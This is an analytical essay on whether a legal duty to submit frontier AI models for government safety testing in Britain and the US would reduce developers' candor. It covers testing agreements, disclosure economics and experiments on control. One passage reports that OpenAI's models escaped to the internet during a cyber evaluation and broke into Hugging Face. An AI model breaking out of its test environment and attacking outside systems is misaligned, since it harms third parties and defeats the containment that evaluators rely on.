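# Would mandatory AI safety testing make developers less candid with government testers?

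## What developers tell government testers, and what a mandate would change

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test advanced AI models, often before public release. No law in either country requires companies to take part. The companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, give the testers early access under agreements that they can decline or leave without legal penalty. Parliamentary committees and campaign groups have called for a legal duty instead. One objection is that a duty would make developers less candid, where candor means telling testers all they know about a model's risks, early and without being asked, including findings that hurt the developer. According to this objection, developers talk openly because nothing compels them to, and under a mandate they would instead submit paperwork cleared by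 lawyers.

Whether that is right depends on what developers tell the testers now, and on which parts of it a law could reach.

### The testers and their agreements

Britain's tester is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed in February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI was also called an AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026, AISI has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, some of them from the companies whose models they test, while CAISI gets $10 million a year.

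Neither AISI nor CAISI is a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. CAISI is even less secure, because Congress had passed no law to give it permanent standing as of May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

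The British arrangement began with promises of pre-release access that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic made before the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. In the United States, Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to sign memoranda, in August 2024. These give the American institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated theirs. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on still unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

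Developers also "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. A commercial model has training and filters that make it refuse, say, to help with a weapon. A tester who sees only refusals learns how well the safeguards work, but little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. The AI Security Institute therefore asks, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, for a "helpful-only" version (the model without its training to refuse), a way to switch the other safeguards on and off, and access to fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the tester chooses.

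Testers report their findings to the developer, ideally before release. The developer decides how to respond, and NIST calls any resulting changes "voluntary product improvements". AISI does not certify systems; it considers the science too young for anyone to say confidently that a system is safe.

Developers benefit from working with government testers. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that CAISI's technical, scientific and national security expertise complements the company's own testing, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* similarly argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Developers would presumably still want that help if the law required them to cooperate. This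 is one reason to doubt that a mandate would end all useful conversation with testers.

### Four kinds of information

"Sharing with the government" covers access to the model, internal test results, informal early warnings and incident reports. Legislators have a lot of influence over some of these and very little over others.

Access is the easiest to write into a statute. The text can specify the model version, the state of its safeguards, the testers' fine-tuning rights and how many weeks testing will last, and testers know at once whether they can log in. Developers could still comply badly. *Safety first?* (2024), a critique of AISI by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, warns about "bait-and-switch" because small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably, so tests on one version may reveal little about the version on sale.

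The time available for testing is another weakness. AISI has described three tiers of testing, in which a worrying result in one tier triggers the next. Automated tests take one to two weeks including the report, tests with manual work take another one to two, and full expert red-teaming, in which specialists attack the model as a malicious user would, can take several more. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposes a voluntary window of two or three weeks before release. On AISI's schedule, that window would close at about the time expert red-teaming begins, and the models that needed red-teaming would be those with the most worrying early results.

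Internal test results pose a different problem. AISI asks developers for the results of their own evaluations, which it uses to calibrate its own, and for regular technical discussions with the staff who know the model best. A statute can require developers to disclose the results, and an inspector with a right to see the files can check whether they disclosed everything they had. But the scores depend on elicitation, the effort that goes into drawing out a model's full abilities. Better prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolding (software around the model that gives it tools or repeated attempts) can all raise them. AISI concedes that it has a long way to go before it can claim to draw as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could. A developer can truthfully report a low score from a half-hearted test, and a duty to disclose results does not make it test harder. A statute can also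 require engineers to meet the testers, but it can hardly make them mention an odd trick that got the model to do much better.

That sort of remark is close to an informal early warning, in which a researcher mentions that the new model behaves strangely on long tasks, weeks before any document exists. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee in September 2026 that the institute is "in daily conversation with industry partners", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. This shows that the two sides talk, but not what developers disclose. Parliament could impose a duty to report "any serious concern", but to prove a breach, a prosecutor would have to show that someone held the concern on a particular date. The best proof would be a written note, which staff can choose not to write, so testers depend almost entirely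 on goodwill for these warnings.

Incident reports are a mixed case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the internet during a cyber evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* recounts. A break-in of this sort has a victim with its own logs, so a developer that keeps quiet runs a real risk of exposure. A near miss that never leaves the developer's network has no outside witness. Lawmakers can define both and set deadlines for both, but they can expect to catch silence only about the former. (Developers are not the only possible source here. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament by the British AI minister, counted AISI itself among the bodies that had reported incidents over the summer.)

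### What a mandate could require

People who call for mandatory testing may have different laws in mind. A duty to test requires the developer to run evaluations. A parliamentary committee's report on large language models called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, according to the Society for Computers & Law. This duty alone doesn't require the developer to share anything with the government. A duty to give access lets the government do the testing, and the Ada Lovelace Institute wants that access to cover training data and documentation as well as the model. A duty to report requires the developer to disclose its own findings.

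The United States tried a reporting duty under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the American institute, explained the rule in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at a Washington think tank. Companies that used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) to train a model would have to report that the model existed and what red-team testing they were doing. The government would keep the reports confidential. When the interviewer asked whether companies would also have to report safety problems, Kelly replied that the rules were not yet final. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

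Most models on the market at the time had used about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold. Kelly said that her institute was not limiting itself to models above the threshold, because smaller ones such as Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o were also showing new abilities. A legal duty needs a trigger that a court can verify, and any such trigger will leave out some of what a tester would like to know. Under a voluntary agreement, the tester can ask for that information too, though the developer can refuse.

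Any of these duties can come without a penalty, with fines, or with hold power, which is legal authority to delay or block a release. Hold power probably matters most for candor, because a frank remark could then delay or stop a launch. It also matters who has this power. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes making AISI itself the regulator, so an engineer who confided in a tester would be confiding in the body that can stop the release. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes a different plan, from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of the House of Commons. Under that plan, a new regulator, separate from AISI, could pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit deployment, while AISI would supply technical evidence. The tester would no longer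 be the enforcer, but how safe a developer felt would still depend on what AISI was allowed or obliged to pass on.

A government tester can also be established by statute without having the power to compel developers. The British government told an earlier committee that it would put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role" with developers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. As described, this change would not by itself put developers' candor at risk.

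### The candor claim and the people who come close to making it

In its strongest form the claim consists of two propositions:

1. Voluntary arrangements produce early and informal sharing. A researcher can pass on a half-formed worry because an incomplete or mistaken statement has no legal consequences. The company allows it because it gets expert help, and because it can leave if the tester abuses its trust.
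2. Compulsion produces minimal compliance. Once a statute lists what a developer must hand over, the list becomes the definition of enough. Anything beyond it is a possible exhibit in a later case, so lawyers read everything first and advise against extras.

The second proposition is that developers would volunteer less to testers because a mandate compelled them to disclose some things. If a mandate added written reports and the daily conversations carried on as before, testers would know more, and nobody would have a complaint about candor. The proposition could be true of a mandate that includes hold power but false of one that only requires developers to give access.

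Officials and scholars mostly imply the candor claim rather than argue for it. Kelly told her CSIS interviewer that AI was so new and changeable that her institute had to be nimble, and "it's why we're not a regulatory organization". She also said that companies were "eager to work with us". Together these remarks sound like the candor claim, but her reason for staying out of regulation was speed, and she attributed the companies' eagerness to the fact that an accident would set back the whole industry. Companies would still have that motive if testing became mandatory. Computer Weekly quoted Kanishka Narayan, the British minister, praising "working directly with developers" to find and fix flaws before wide use. In evidence to Parliament in July 2026, he acknowledged that legislation might come eventually but noted that AISI already receives pre-deployment access. His point suggests that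 a law may not be needed yet, but it leaves open whether one would do damage.

Ball and Frazier come closest to the claim that mandatory testing would make developers less candid. They warn that an agency which receives model information must handle it carefully, "lest labs conclude that cooperation invites leakage rather than partnership". Their concern is how the government treats the information after receiving it, a problem that would arise in a voluntary scheme that leaked and might not arise in a compulsory one with strict confidentiality. People who defend the claim often seem to have in mind both compulsion and careless or punitive use of the information, but evidence that one reduces candor is not evidence that the other does.

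OpenAI has suggested that Britain needs AI-specific rules with a central role for AISI, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*. This fits poorly with the idea that developers would stop sharing information with testers if the law required testing, although a company may well ask for a law that it expects to help write.

### The case against relying on goodwill

The Ada Lovelace Institute made the opposing case in May 2024, after speaking to dozens of people who work on AI evaluations. It argued that voluntary testing covers only the developers who agree to it. According to press reports at the time, three of the four major developers had not given AISI the pre-release access it asked for, and Computer Weekly reported that a parliamentary committee had raised the same worry. Developers who did grant access usually let testers send prompts to the model through a programming interface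 but not see the training data. Many of the evaluators said that current practice suited companies better than the public or regulators. Ada concluded that a testing regime is meaningful only with statutory power to approve products before they reach the market.

Access improved afterwards but was then interrupted again. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI beforehand, the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American authorities had tested them. By 12 October Narayan had announced that AISI was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to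 The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

This episode is better evidence that access is fragile, as Ada argues, than that developers are unwilling, since at least part of the pressure seems to have come from Washington. It also shows a limit of Ada's remedy, which is to make access a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people. In September 2026, that condition would have made American companies choose between a British statute and a request from their own government, and they might not have chosen the statute.

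Testers may also hold back under a voluntary system, because an institute that needs an invitation to come back has a motive to word its findings gently, publish late or leave an awkward question unasked. Ada does not accuse AISI of this and gives no example of a softened report, so the concern is an inference from incentives. It follows from the two roles AISI gives itself, independent verifier of companies' claims and "constructive partner" to the same companies. If the inference is right, it undercuts the candor claim, since developers might be open with a voluntary tester partly because the tester can do so little to hurt them.

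Some testimony suggests that staff at AI companies may already hold back warnings. Former employees told the Commons committee that commercial pressures, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns. They were describing the industry in general, not their dealings with AISI. But these pressures, none of which came from a testing mandate, could also limit informal warnings to AISI, because those warnings have to start with someone on the staff.

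### Why candor is hard to measure

A mandate could lower the share of worrying findings that developers pass on to government testers while raising the number that testers learn about. Suppose a developer knows of 8 worrying findings about a model and passes on 6. A new law then makes it test more, so that it knows of 24 and passes on 12. The number of reports doubles, but the share passed on falls from three quarters to a half. Testers can't see that fall because they don't know what the developer withheld, so the number of reports they receive is a poor guide to its candor. A government might still sensibly prefer the second situation, because it would know of twice as many problems.

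Good evidence requires an independent way to establish what a firm knew. After a disaster or lawsuit, investigators can sometimes compare a firm's internal files with what it told the authority and when. Researchers can also sometimes compare similar groups of firms when a rule changes for only one of them. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher knows the truth because she set up the facts. If mandatory testing makes developers less candid, a new mandate should lead to fewer voluntary disclosures, longer delays between discovery and disclosure, and more reports close to the deadline. The gap between what firms say and what later turns out to be true should also widen. If these effects appear only where testers can punish firms or publish what they learn, the cause is how the information is used rather than compulsion itself.

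In AI, the internal records of government testing are mostly closed to outsiders. AISI's staff are bound by strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint. The institute uses code names for companies and individual tests, and shares details internally only with those who need them. These precautions are sensible for unreleased products, but they mean that outsiders see roughly what AISI and the developer are willing to publish. Even an insider would struggle to judge some cases. When AISI gets a higher score than the developer reported, the developer may have hidden something, or AISI's testers may have been better at eliciting the model's capabilities. Before a test begins, AISI drafts the form of its results and the headline statements it expects, so an auditor with access could, in principle, usefully compare that draft with the published version to check whether the findings were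 softened.

Voluntary testing is also less voluntary than its name implies. Ball and Frazier advise companies to cooperate partly because it gives them the best chance of heading off a compulsory scheme. CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI one day after reports that the White House was considering compulsory review. Developers may be sharing some of what they now share to avoid a law. If so, their current openness doesn't show how they would behave if nobody were proposing a mandate.

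## Economic models of testing and disclosure

Since about 1980, economists have modelled when a firm will disclose bad news about its own product, and what changes if the law requires it to. Most of the models concern sellers and buyers, and assume that firms care only about profit. Several suggest that developers under a mandate might avoid finding out about problems with their systems. People who defend the candor claim tend to overlook this danger, and worry instead that developers would hold back what they already know.

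### Why a firm might disclose bad news without a duty

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes, but he cannot lie. If he says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller says, so he may as well give the true number.

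Unraveling is economists' term for a chain of voluntary disclosures. The seller with the best product discloses to stand out from the rest, then the next best has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst stays silent. Paul Milgrom worked out a game-theoretic version. Applied to AI, the argument is that if everyone knows a developer has tested a model for, say, help with biological weapons, and the developer refuses to show AISI the result, AISI will infer that the result was bad, so a legal duty to disclose it would add nothing.

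Grossman relied on strong assumptions: the seller knows the product's quality, buyers know that he knows, and anyone can check his statement afterwards at no cost. Grossman pointed out that many statements don't meet the last condition, such as a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A researcher's unwritten hunch about a new model doesn't meet it either, so nobody can draw a conclusion if she doesn't mention it. Unraveling might lead developers to disclose test results, but it does little to make them share informal early warnings.

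For sellers to disclose, silence must also leave them worse off. In Grossman's market, buyers pay less for a silent seller's apples. AISI isn't a buyer, so it can't penalize silence this way. It could test a silent developer's model more closely or write a less favorable report, but a developer that dislikes this treatment can stop giving access. The pressure to disclose is therefore weaker under a voluntary arrangement than in the apple market.

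Dranove and Jin's review of this literature, *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), lists eight assumptions behind unraveling and concludes that it often fails in practice. Restaurants, for example, usually didn't publish their hygiene reports until regulators required it. Even cigarette makers with less harmful brands were reluctant to disclose long-term harm, because the news would have reduced demand for every brand. AI developers may have a similar problem, since one company's frank account of a dangerous capability raises questions about every company's models.

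Buyers may also be too trusting. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin in which people disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Specialists at a government institute are presumably more suspicious than the average shopper, so excessive trust should be less of a problem there.

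### When outsiders cannot tell whether the firm has tested

For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that outsiders know the firm has the information. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that when outsiders are unsure of this, a firm with bad news can keep quiet and pass for a firm with no news.

An invented example shows how much developers can hide this way. Suppose every model has a risk between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely, and a thorough test reveals the exact figure. A quarter of developers have not tested. Outsiders can't tell which ones, so they judge every silent developer by the average risk of the silent group. A developer that has tested will then disclose a risk below 67 and conceal a higher one. At that cut-off, half of the silent group consists of untested models, with an average risk of 50, and the other half consists of tested models, with an average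 risk of 83. The average for the whole group is 67, so no developer would gain by changing its choice. Among the developers that tested, the third with the most dangerous models conceal their results.

If *u* is the share of developers that have not tested, the cut-off is 100/(1 + √*u*). Even when only 1% have not tested, the cut-off is about 91, so developers with the worst 9% of results still stay silent. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, describe such firms as benefiting from the presence of firms that honestly do not know their risks.

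Unlike shoppers, government testers talk to the developer's engineers and can ask which evaluations the company has run. But a developer under a voluntary agreement does not have to answer.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A duty to disclose stops sellers from hiding test results, but it may also remove their reason to test. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) presents the paradox that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

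The paradox is easiest to see when testing costs nothing, which is how Polinsky and Shavell describe the 1985 model. (Dranove and Jin describe it as a model of costly testing.) Without a duty to disclose, buyers don't believe a seller who claims not to have tested, because he could have tested for free and hidden a bad result. They take his silence as a sign of a bad result, and unraveling forces him to disclose. With a duty, buyers believe the same claim, because a seller who had tested would have had to reveal the result. They conclude that he doesn't know how good his product is and treat it as average.

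Polinsky and Shavell built a fuller model in which testing costs some firms more than others. Each firm can pay to learn the expected harm from its product, *h*. Buyers know the range of possible harms but not whether a particular firm has tested. If π(*h*) is a firm's profit when buyers believe the harm is *h*, *f* is the probability density of *h*, and *H* is the harm that buyers assume when a firm stays silent, then a test is worth

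- ∫₀ᴴ [π(*h*) − π(*H*)] *f*(*h*) d*h* without a duty to disclose, and
- E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]) with one.

A test is always worth more to a firm that has no duty to disclose the result. If the firm tests, it can hide a bad result. If it doesn't test, it suffers because buyers suspect it of hiding one.

The invented example shows how the two effects compare. Let a developer's profit fall by one point for each point of risk that outsiders expect, and keep the quarter of developers that find testing too expensive. Without a duty, a test is worth about 22 points on average to the developer. With a duty it is worth nothing, because good results gain on average exactly what bad results lose. Only a quarter of that drop comes from losing the freedom to hide bad results. The other three quarters come from the alibi, since outsiders no longer suspect a developer that hasn't tested. (In Polinsky and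 Shavell's own model, a test keeps some value under a duty because a firm that knows its risk can set a better price.)

Buyers who know that firms must disclose have no reason to suspect an untested product. But a government tester can adopt a policy of treating untested models as dangerous, which in the example would restore most of the incentive to test.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that society could be better off under either mandatory or voluntary disclosure. Their argument for voluntary disclosure gives little support to the claim that mandatory testing would make developers less candid. Firms in their model test more when they can withhold results, but they never volunteer unfavourable ones, which are the results AISI and CAISI mainly want.

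Less testing is also not always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure leads people to spend too much on acquiring information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. Buyers, however, might need to be allowed to stay silent. For instance, an oil company would have little reason to pay for a survey of a farm before making an offer if it had to show the farmer the results. A developer is in the seller's position.

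*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* qualifies Shavell's result with a model in which owners know more than buyers even before investigating. In that model, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome, and voluntary disclosure is sometimes better. Shavell's favourable conclusion about mandatory disclosure may therefore not apply to AI developers, because they trained their systems and watched them for months, and so surely know more than the government at the outset.

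Compulsion can also change what firms volunteer. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) modelled firms that face lawsuits for failing to disclose bad news. The threat of lawsuits leads them to volunteer less good news, presumably because silence is reassuring once firms must disclose bad news. This resembles the candor claim's prediction that firms under a duty will volunteer less, except that the missing disclosures are of good news. Marinovic and Varas also find that a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get more information to investors.

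### Requiring the tests as well

If firms respond to a duty to disclose by not testing, a government could require the tests too. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly control what firms investigate, it should require them to disclose what they find, but they doubt that regulators know enough to have that control. For example, American bicycle makers have to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers have to expose a mattress to a flame of a set strength for 30 minutes, but they don't have to continue for longer or find out whether the smoke is toxic.

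A brake test has a fixed procedure, but a test of an AI model does not, so a developer that would rather not know its model's capabilities can meet a duty to test by making only a weak attempt to elicit them. Banks are a real example of firms that must measure their own risk but have some choice over how, since they calculate some of their own capital requirements with internal risk models.

DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, studied sellers who choose which test to run on an asset they know little about. They found that sellers are likely to favor simple pass/fail tests, and that a planner could get more information, at a lower total cost of testing, by raising the standard for a pass. The sellers in the model want a better price, so the result may not apply neatly to a company facing a safety regulator. But it suggests that if a law let developers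 choose the test, the government would learn little from many of the passes.

Requiring developers to give the government access avoids part of this problem because the government runs the tests itself, but its testers would still depend on tips from the developer's engineers.

### Penalties for telling and for hiding

Another group of models assumes that the person deciding whether to disclose already has the unfavorable information. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models people who have committed a harmful act and can either report it and pay a penalty *r* or stay silent. The authority examines those who stay silent with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *s* on anyone it catches. People report if *r* ≤ *p* × *s*. For example, if the penalty for being caught is 100 and the chance of examination is 10%, people report when the penalty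 for reporting is 10 or less.

Setting *r* at 10 leaves the deterrent unchanged, because the act costs the offender 10 on average either way. The authority saves money by not examining people who report, and those people exchange an uncertain cost for a known one. Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to acts of different gravity and find that the authority should most often examine those who report nothing. The equivalent for AI would be to scrutinize most closely the developers that say they have found no problems.

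If examiners miss half of the violations they look for, the penalty for a reported violation has to fall from 10 to 5 before people will report. Testers with little time and imperfect elicitation, such as AISI's, are likely to miss some flaws, so they need to treat a developer that reports one leniently, unless the penalty for hiding it is very large.

Under a voluntary arrangement, a tester imposes no penalty for hiding a flaw. The condition for reporting is then *r* ≤ 0, so a purely self-interested developer would share only findings whose disclosure does it no harm or brings it some benefit. Lawsuits and bad publicity still impose some penalty. But in this model, making testing voluntary does not in itself make developers more candid. They report because reporting does them little harm or because hiding is risky, and a mandate can make hiding riskier.

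In Kaplow and Shavell's analysis, offenders always know what they have done, but a developer may not know that its model has a dangerous flaw and can avoid finding out by not testing for one. A heavy penalty for concealment should make developers report the flaws they have found, but if reporting also harms them, the penalty gives them a reason to find fewer.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer's new model has a 20% chance of containing a dangerous flaw. A thorough test costs 1 and would certainly find it. If nobody finds the flaw before release, it will cost the developer 8 in lawsuits, lost customers and emergency repairs. If the developer finds it first, the repair costs 2. A long government delay to the release would cost 10.

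Suppose first that the developer can test in secret. The test saves 6 if there is a flaw, so its expected net value is 0.2 × (8 − 2) − 1 = 0.2. This gain is small, but it is enough for the developer to test.

Now suppose a law requires the developer to report any flaw it finds, and a report always leads to the long delay. The test is then worth 0.2 × (8 − 2 − 10) − 1 = −1.8, so the developer doesn't test. The model goes on sale with the flaw in it, and the government receives no report.

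If the delay costs only 0.5, the value is 0.2 × (8 − 2 − 0.5) − 1 = 0.1, and the developer tests and reports. Testing is worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than 1. With no delay, the test is worth 0.2, the same as a secret test. In this example, the duty to report discourages testing only if a report has costly consequences.

Liability works in the opposite direction. If the undiscovered flaw would cost the developer 20 instead of 8, testing is worth 0.6 even with the long delay. (Polinsky and Shavell reach a related conclusion for firms that must pay for all the harm their products cause. Disclosure rules then make no difference in their basic model, because buyers expect compensation and don't need to know the risk.)

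The size of the delay also affects how thoroughly the developer tests. Suppose the law requires a test, and the developer could comply with a weak one that costs 0.2 and finds the flaw only 5% of the time. With the long delay, the developer loses 0.24 with the weak test and 1.8 with the thorough one, so it chooses the weak test. With a delay that costs 0.5, it still loses money with the weak test but gains 0.1 with the thorough one, so it has a reason to test thoroughly.

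The same fear can stop a developer from telling a government tester about a flaw when there is no mandate. Suppose the developer has tested voluntarily and found the flaw, and the tester's advice would save it 0.5 on the repair. If telling the tester has a probability *q* of triggering the long delay, the developer's expected gain from telling is 0.5 − 10*q*, which is positive only if *q* is below 5%. Although the tester has no hold power, it might pass the finding to a department that does, or a minister might put pressure on the company to delay.

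The example can also show when a duty to report would help. The table assumes that the developer obeys the law and gets the tester's advice whenever it reports.

| Chance that a report triggers the long delay | Voluntary arrangement | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Tests, repairs the flaw and tells the tester | Tests, repairs the flaw and tells the tester |
| Between 5% and 15% | Tests and repairs the flaw, but stays silent | Tests, repairs the flaw and tells the tester |
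| Above 15% | Tests and repairs the flaw, but stays silent | Does not test, and releases the model with any flaw |

Below 5%, the law changes nothing. Between 5% and 15%, the duty makes the developer disclose a finding it would otherwise have kept to itself, and testing is still worthwhile. Above 15%, the duty makes testing no longer worthwhile, which is the harm that critics of mandates fear. Even then, under the voluntary arrangement, the developer repairs the model without telling the government about the flaw. That may be the better outcome for the public, but it is not the candor that defenders of the candor claim describe.

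The exact percentages depend on the invented numbers, but the middle band exists whenever a developer would find it worthwhile to test in secret. Only evidence can show how wide the band is in reality and where current AI developers would fall.

### What the models leave out

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a product harms the people who buy it, so they buy less from a firm that is risky or silent. AI systems can also harm people other than their buyers, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Customers may not care much about risks to outsiders, which would give developers less reason to look for those risks and less to lose by staying silent. If the flaw in the worked example also caused outsiders a loss of 30, a thorough test would be worth 4.2 to society, even with the long delay, but still −1.8 to the developer. This difference strengthens the case for requiring tests, and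 also for liability, which makes the developer pay for harm to outsiders.

Most of the models also describe a single encounter. Grossman deliberately excluded future dealings to give his seller the strongest reason to hide information. Developers, however, deal with the same few government testers at every major release, and a company found to have hidden something can expect less trust and closer scrutiny at the next one. Reputation should therefore make developers more candid than the models predict, provided that hidden findings eventually come out. But concern for reputation could also discourage a company from starting to share. Dranove and Jin mention a model by Grubb in which a seller with a good result stays silent because disclosing it would commit the seller to disclosing a worse result later.

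Economists usually model a firm as one person, but an AI company has many employees who know about a worrying result, and some of them will leave or talk. This makes hidden findings more likely to come out, and it makes deliberate ignorance riskier because an employee can reveal that managers decided not to run a test. Economists have begun to include these employees in their models. Angelucci and Han, for example, ask whether the law should reduce penalties when employees report their firm's misconduct. They note that few schemes are designed for employees, although schemes for companies that report themselves often protect employees too.

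*Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) shows that firms sometimes test rivals' products in the hope of getting them banned, and that testing by a regulator can displace this competitor testing and reduce firms' efforts to comply. The effect would depend on government testing itself, so it could occur whether the testing is voluntary or mandatory.

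A more basic limitation is that firms in these models have the same motives before and after a law passes. If engineers currently help AISI partly out of goodwill, and being forced to help would make them less willing, a mandate could reduce candor even if it carried no penalty and never delayed a release.

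## Experiments on control, trust and truthful reporting

The American political scientists Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan made a similar argument about inspectors in *Going by the Book* (1982). They studied fields such as workplace safety and nursing homes, where legislators had pressed agencies to enforce rules strictly. An inspector who goes by the book cites every violation, whether or not it puts anyone at risk. Managers who find the citations pointless come to resent the inspector. They appeal, do only what the rule requires, and stop mentioning problems the inspector hasn't noticed.

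Bardach and Kagan objected to inspectors using legal power rigidly, not to their having it, so their argument differs from the candor claim, though the two sound much alike. The good inspector they describe overlooks a trivial violation and, in return, gets the manager to fix a serious hazard that no rule covers. She can offer that bargain only because she could have cited the violation. AISI can't offer it because it can't issue citations. Bardach and Kagan also accepted that some firms cheat unless inspectors are strict.

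Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, tried to settle the dispute between strict and lenient enforcement in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They proposed an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the base by trying to persuade every firm. If a firm doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the firm's licence. When the firm cooperates again, the regulator moves back down. A regulator that punishes first loses the goodwill of firms that would have behaved well anyway, while calculating firms will exploit a regulator that can only persuade. Ayres and Braithwaite expected that a regulator with very severe sanctions at the top would rarely need to use them.

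AISI can try to persuade developers but has no penalties to escalate to, so under the enforcement pyramid theory, a mandate with penalties in reserve should make developers more cooperative. But the regulator has to notice when a firm stops cooperating, so the theory applies better to access and test results than to informal warnings, which a firm can more easily withhold unnoticed.

### A game about trust

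Laboratory experiments can compare how people behave with and without controls, though only with students and small sums of money. Case studies and interviews can't show how much the same firms would have volunteered to an inspector without powers. The best-known experiment is reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006).

In their game, one player (the agent) starts with 120 units of money and the other (the principal) starts with nothing. The agent chooses how much to give up, and the principal receives twice that amount. If the agent gives 40, for example, both end up with 80. Before the agent chooses, the principal decides whether to impose a minimum. A purely selfish agent gives only what is required, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose the minimum.

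With a minimum of 5 units, agents gave about 12 on average when the principal imposed it and about 25 when the principal left them free. With a minimum of 10, they gave about 17.5 under control and 23 when free. With a minimum of 20, the gap almost closed, with agents giving about 25 under control and 27 when free. Most agents gave less under control, and most of those who reacted badly said they took the decision as a sign of distrust.

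These averages combine two opposite effects. Suppose that without a minimum, one agent would give nothing and another would give 30. A minimum of 10 forces the first to give 10. If the second takes offence and gives only 20, the principal still gets 30 in total and gains nothing. If the second gives 25, the total rises to 35. A low minimum forces little out of selfish agents but can still offend generous ones, which fits the poor result for the minimum of 5.

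A mandate that required much less than developers already give would resemble that low minimum. The same reasoning suggests a risk to informal conversation, for which legislators can't set an enforceable minimum at all. If a mandate offends engineers, they could share fewer hunches with testers, and nothing else in those conversations would make up for the loss, even if testers gain a lot elsewhere.

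### What survived repetition

Other researchers soon had trouble getting the same result. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) repeated the version with the medium minimum in a note also titled *The Hidden Costs of Control*, which they subtitled an "unsuccessful replication study". Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, then reported four repetitions of the low and medium versions with 476 students. They largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, in that some agents give less when the principal controls them. But contrary to the original study, the loss was usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of the minimum.

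Ziegelmeyer and his co-authors also gave their students the original questionnaire, which asks people how motivated they would feel in imaginary work situations. The students' answers did resemble the original ones. People said control would put them off, but they reacted more mildly when real money was at stake. The researchers then ran the game with 228 more people, who received a flat fee whatever they chose. With only imaginary money at stake, the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed its benefits.

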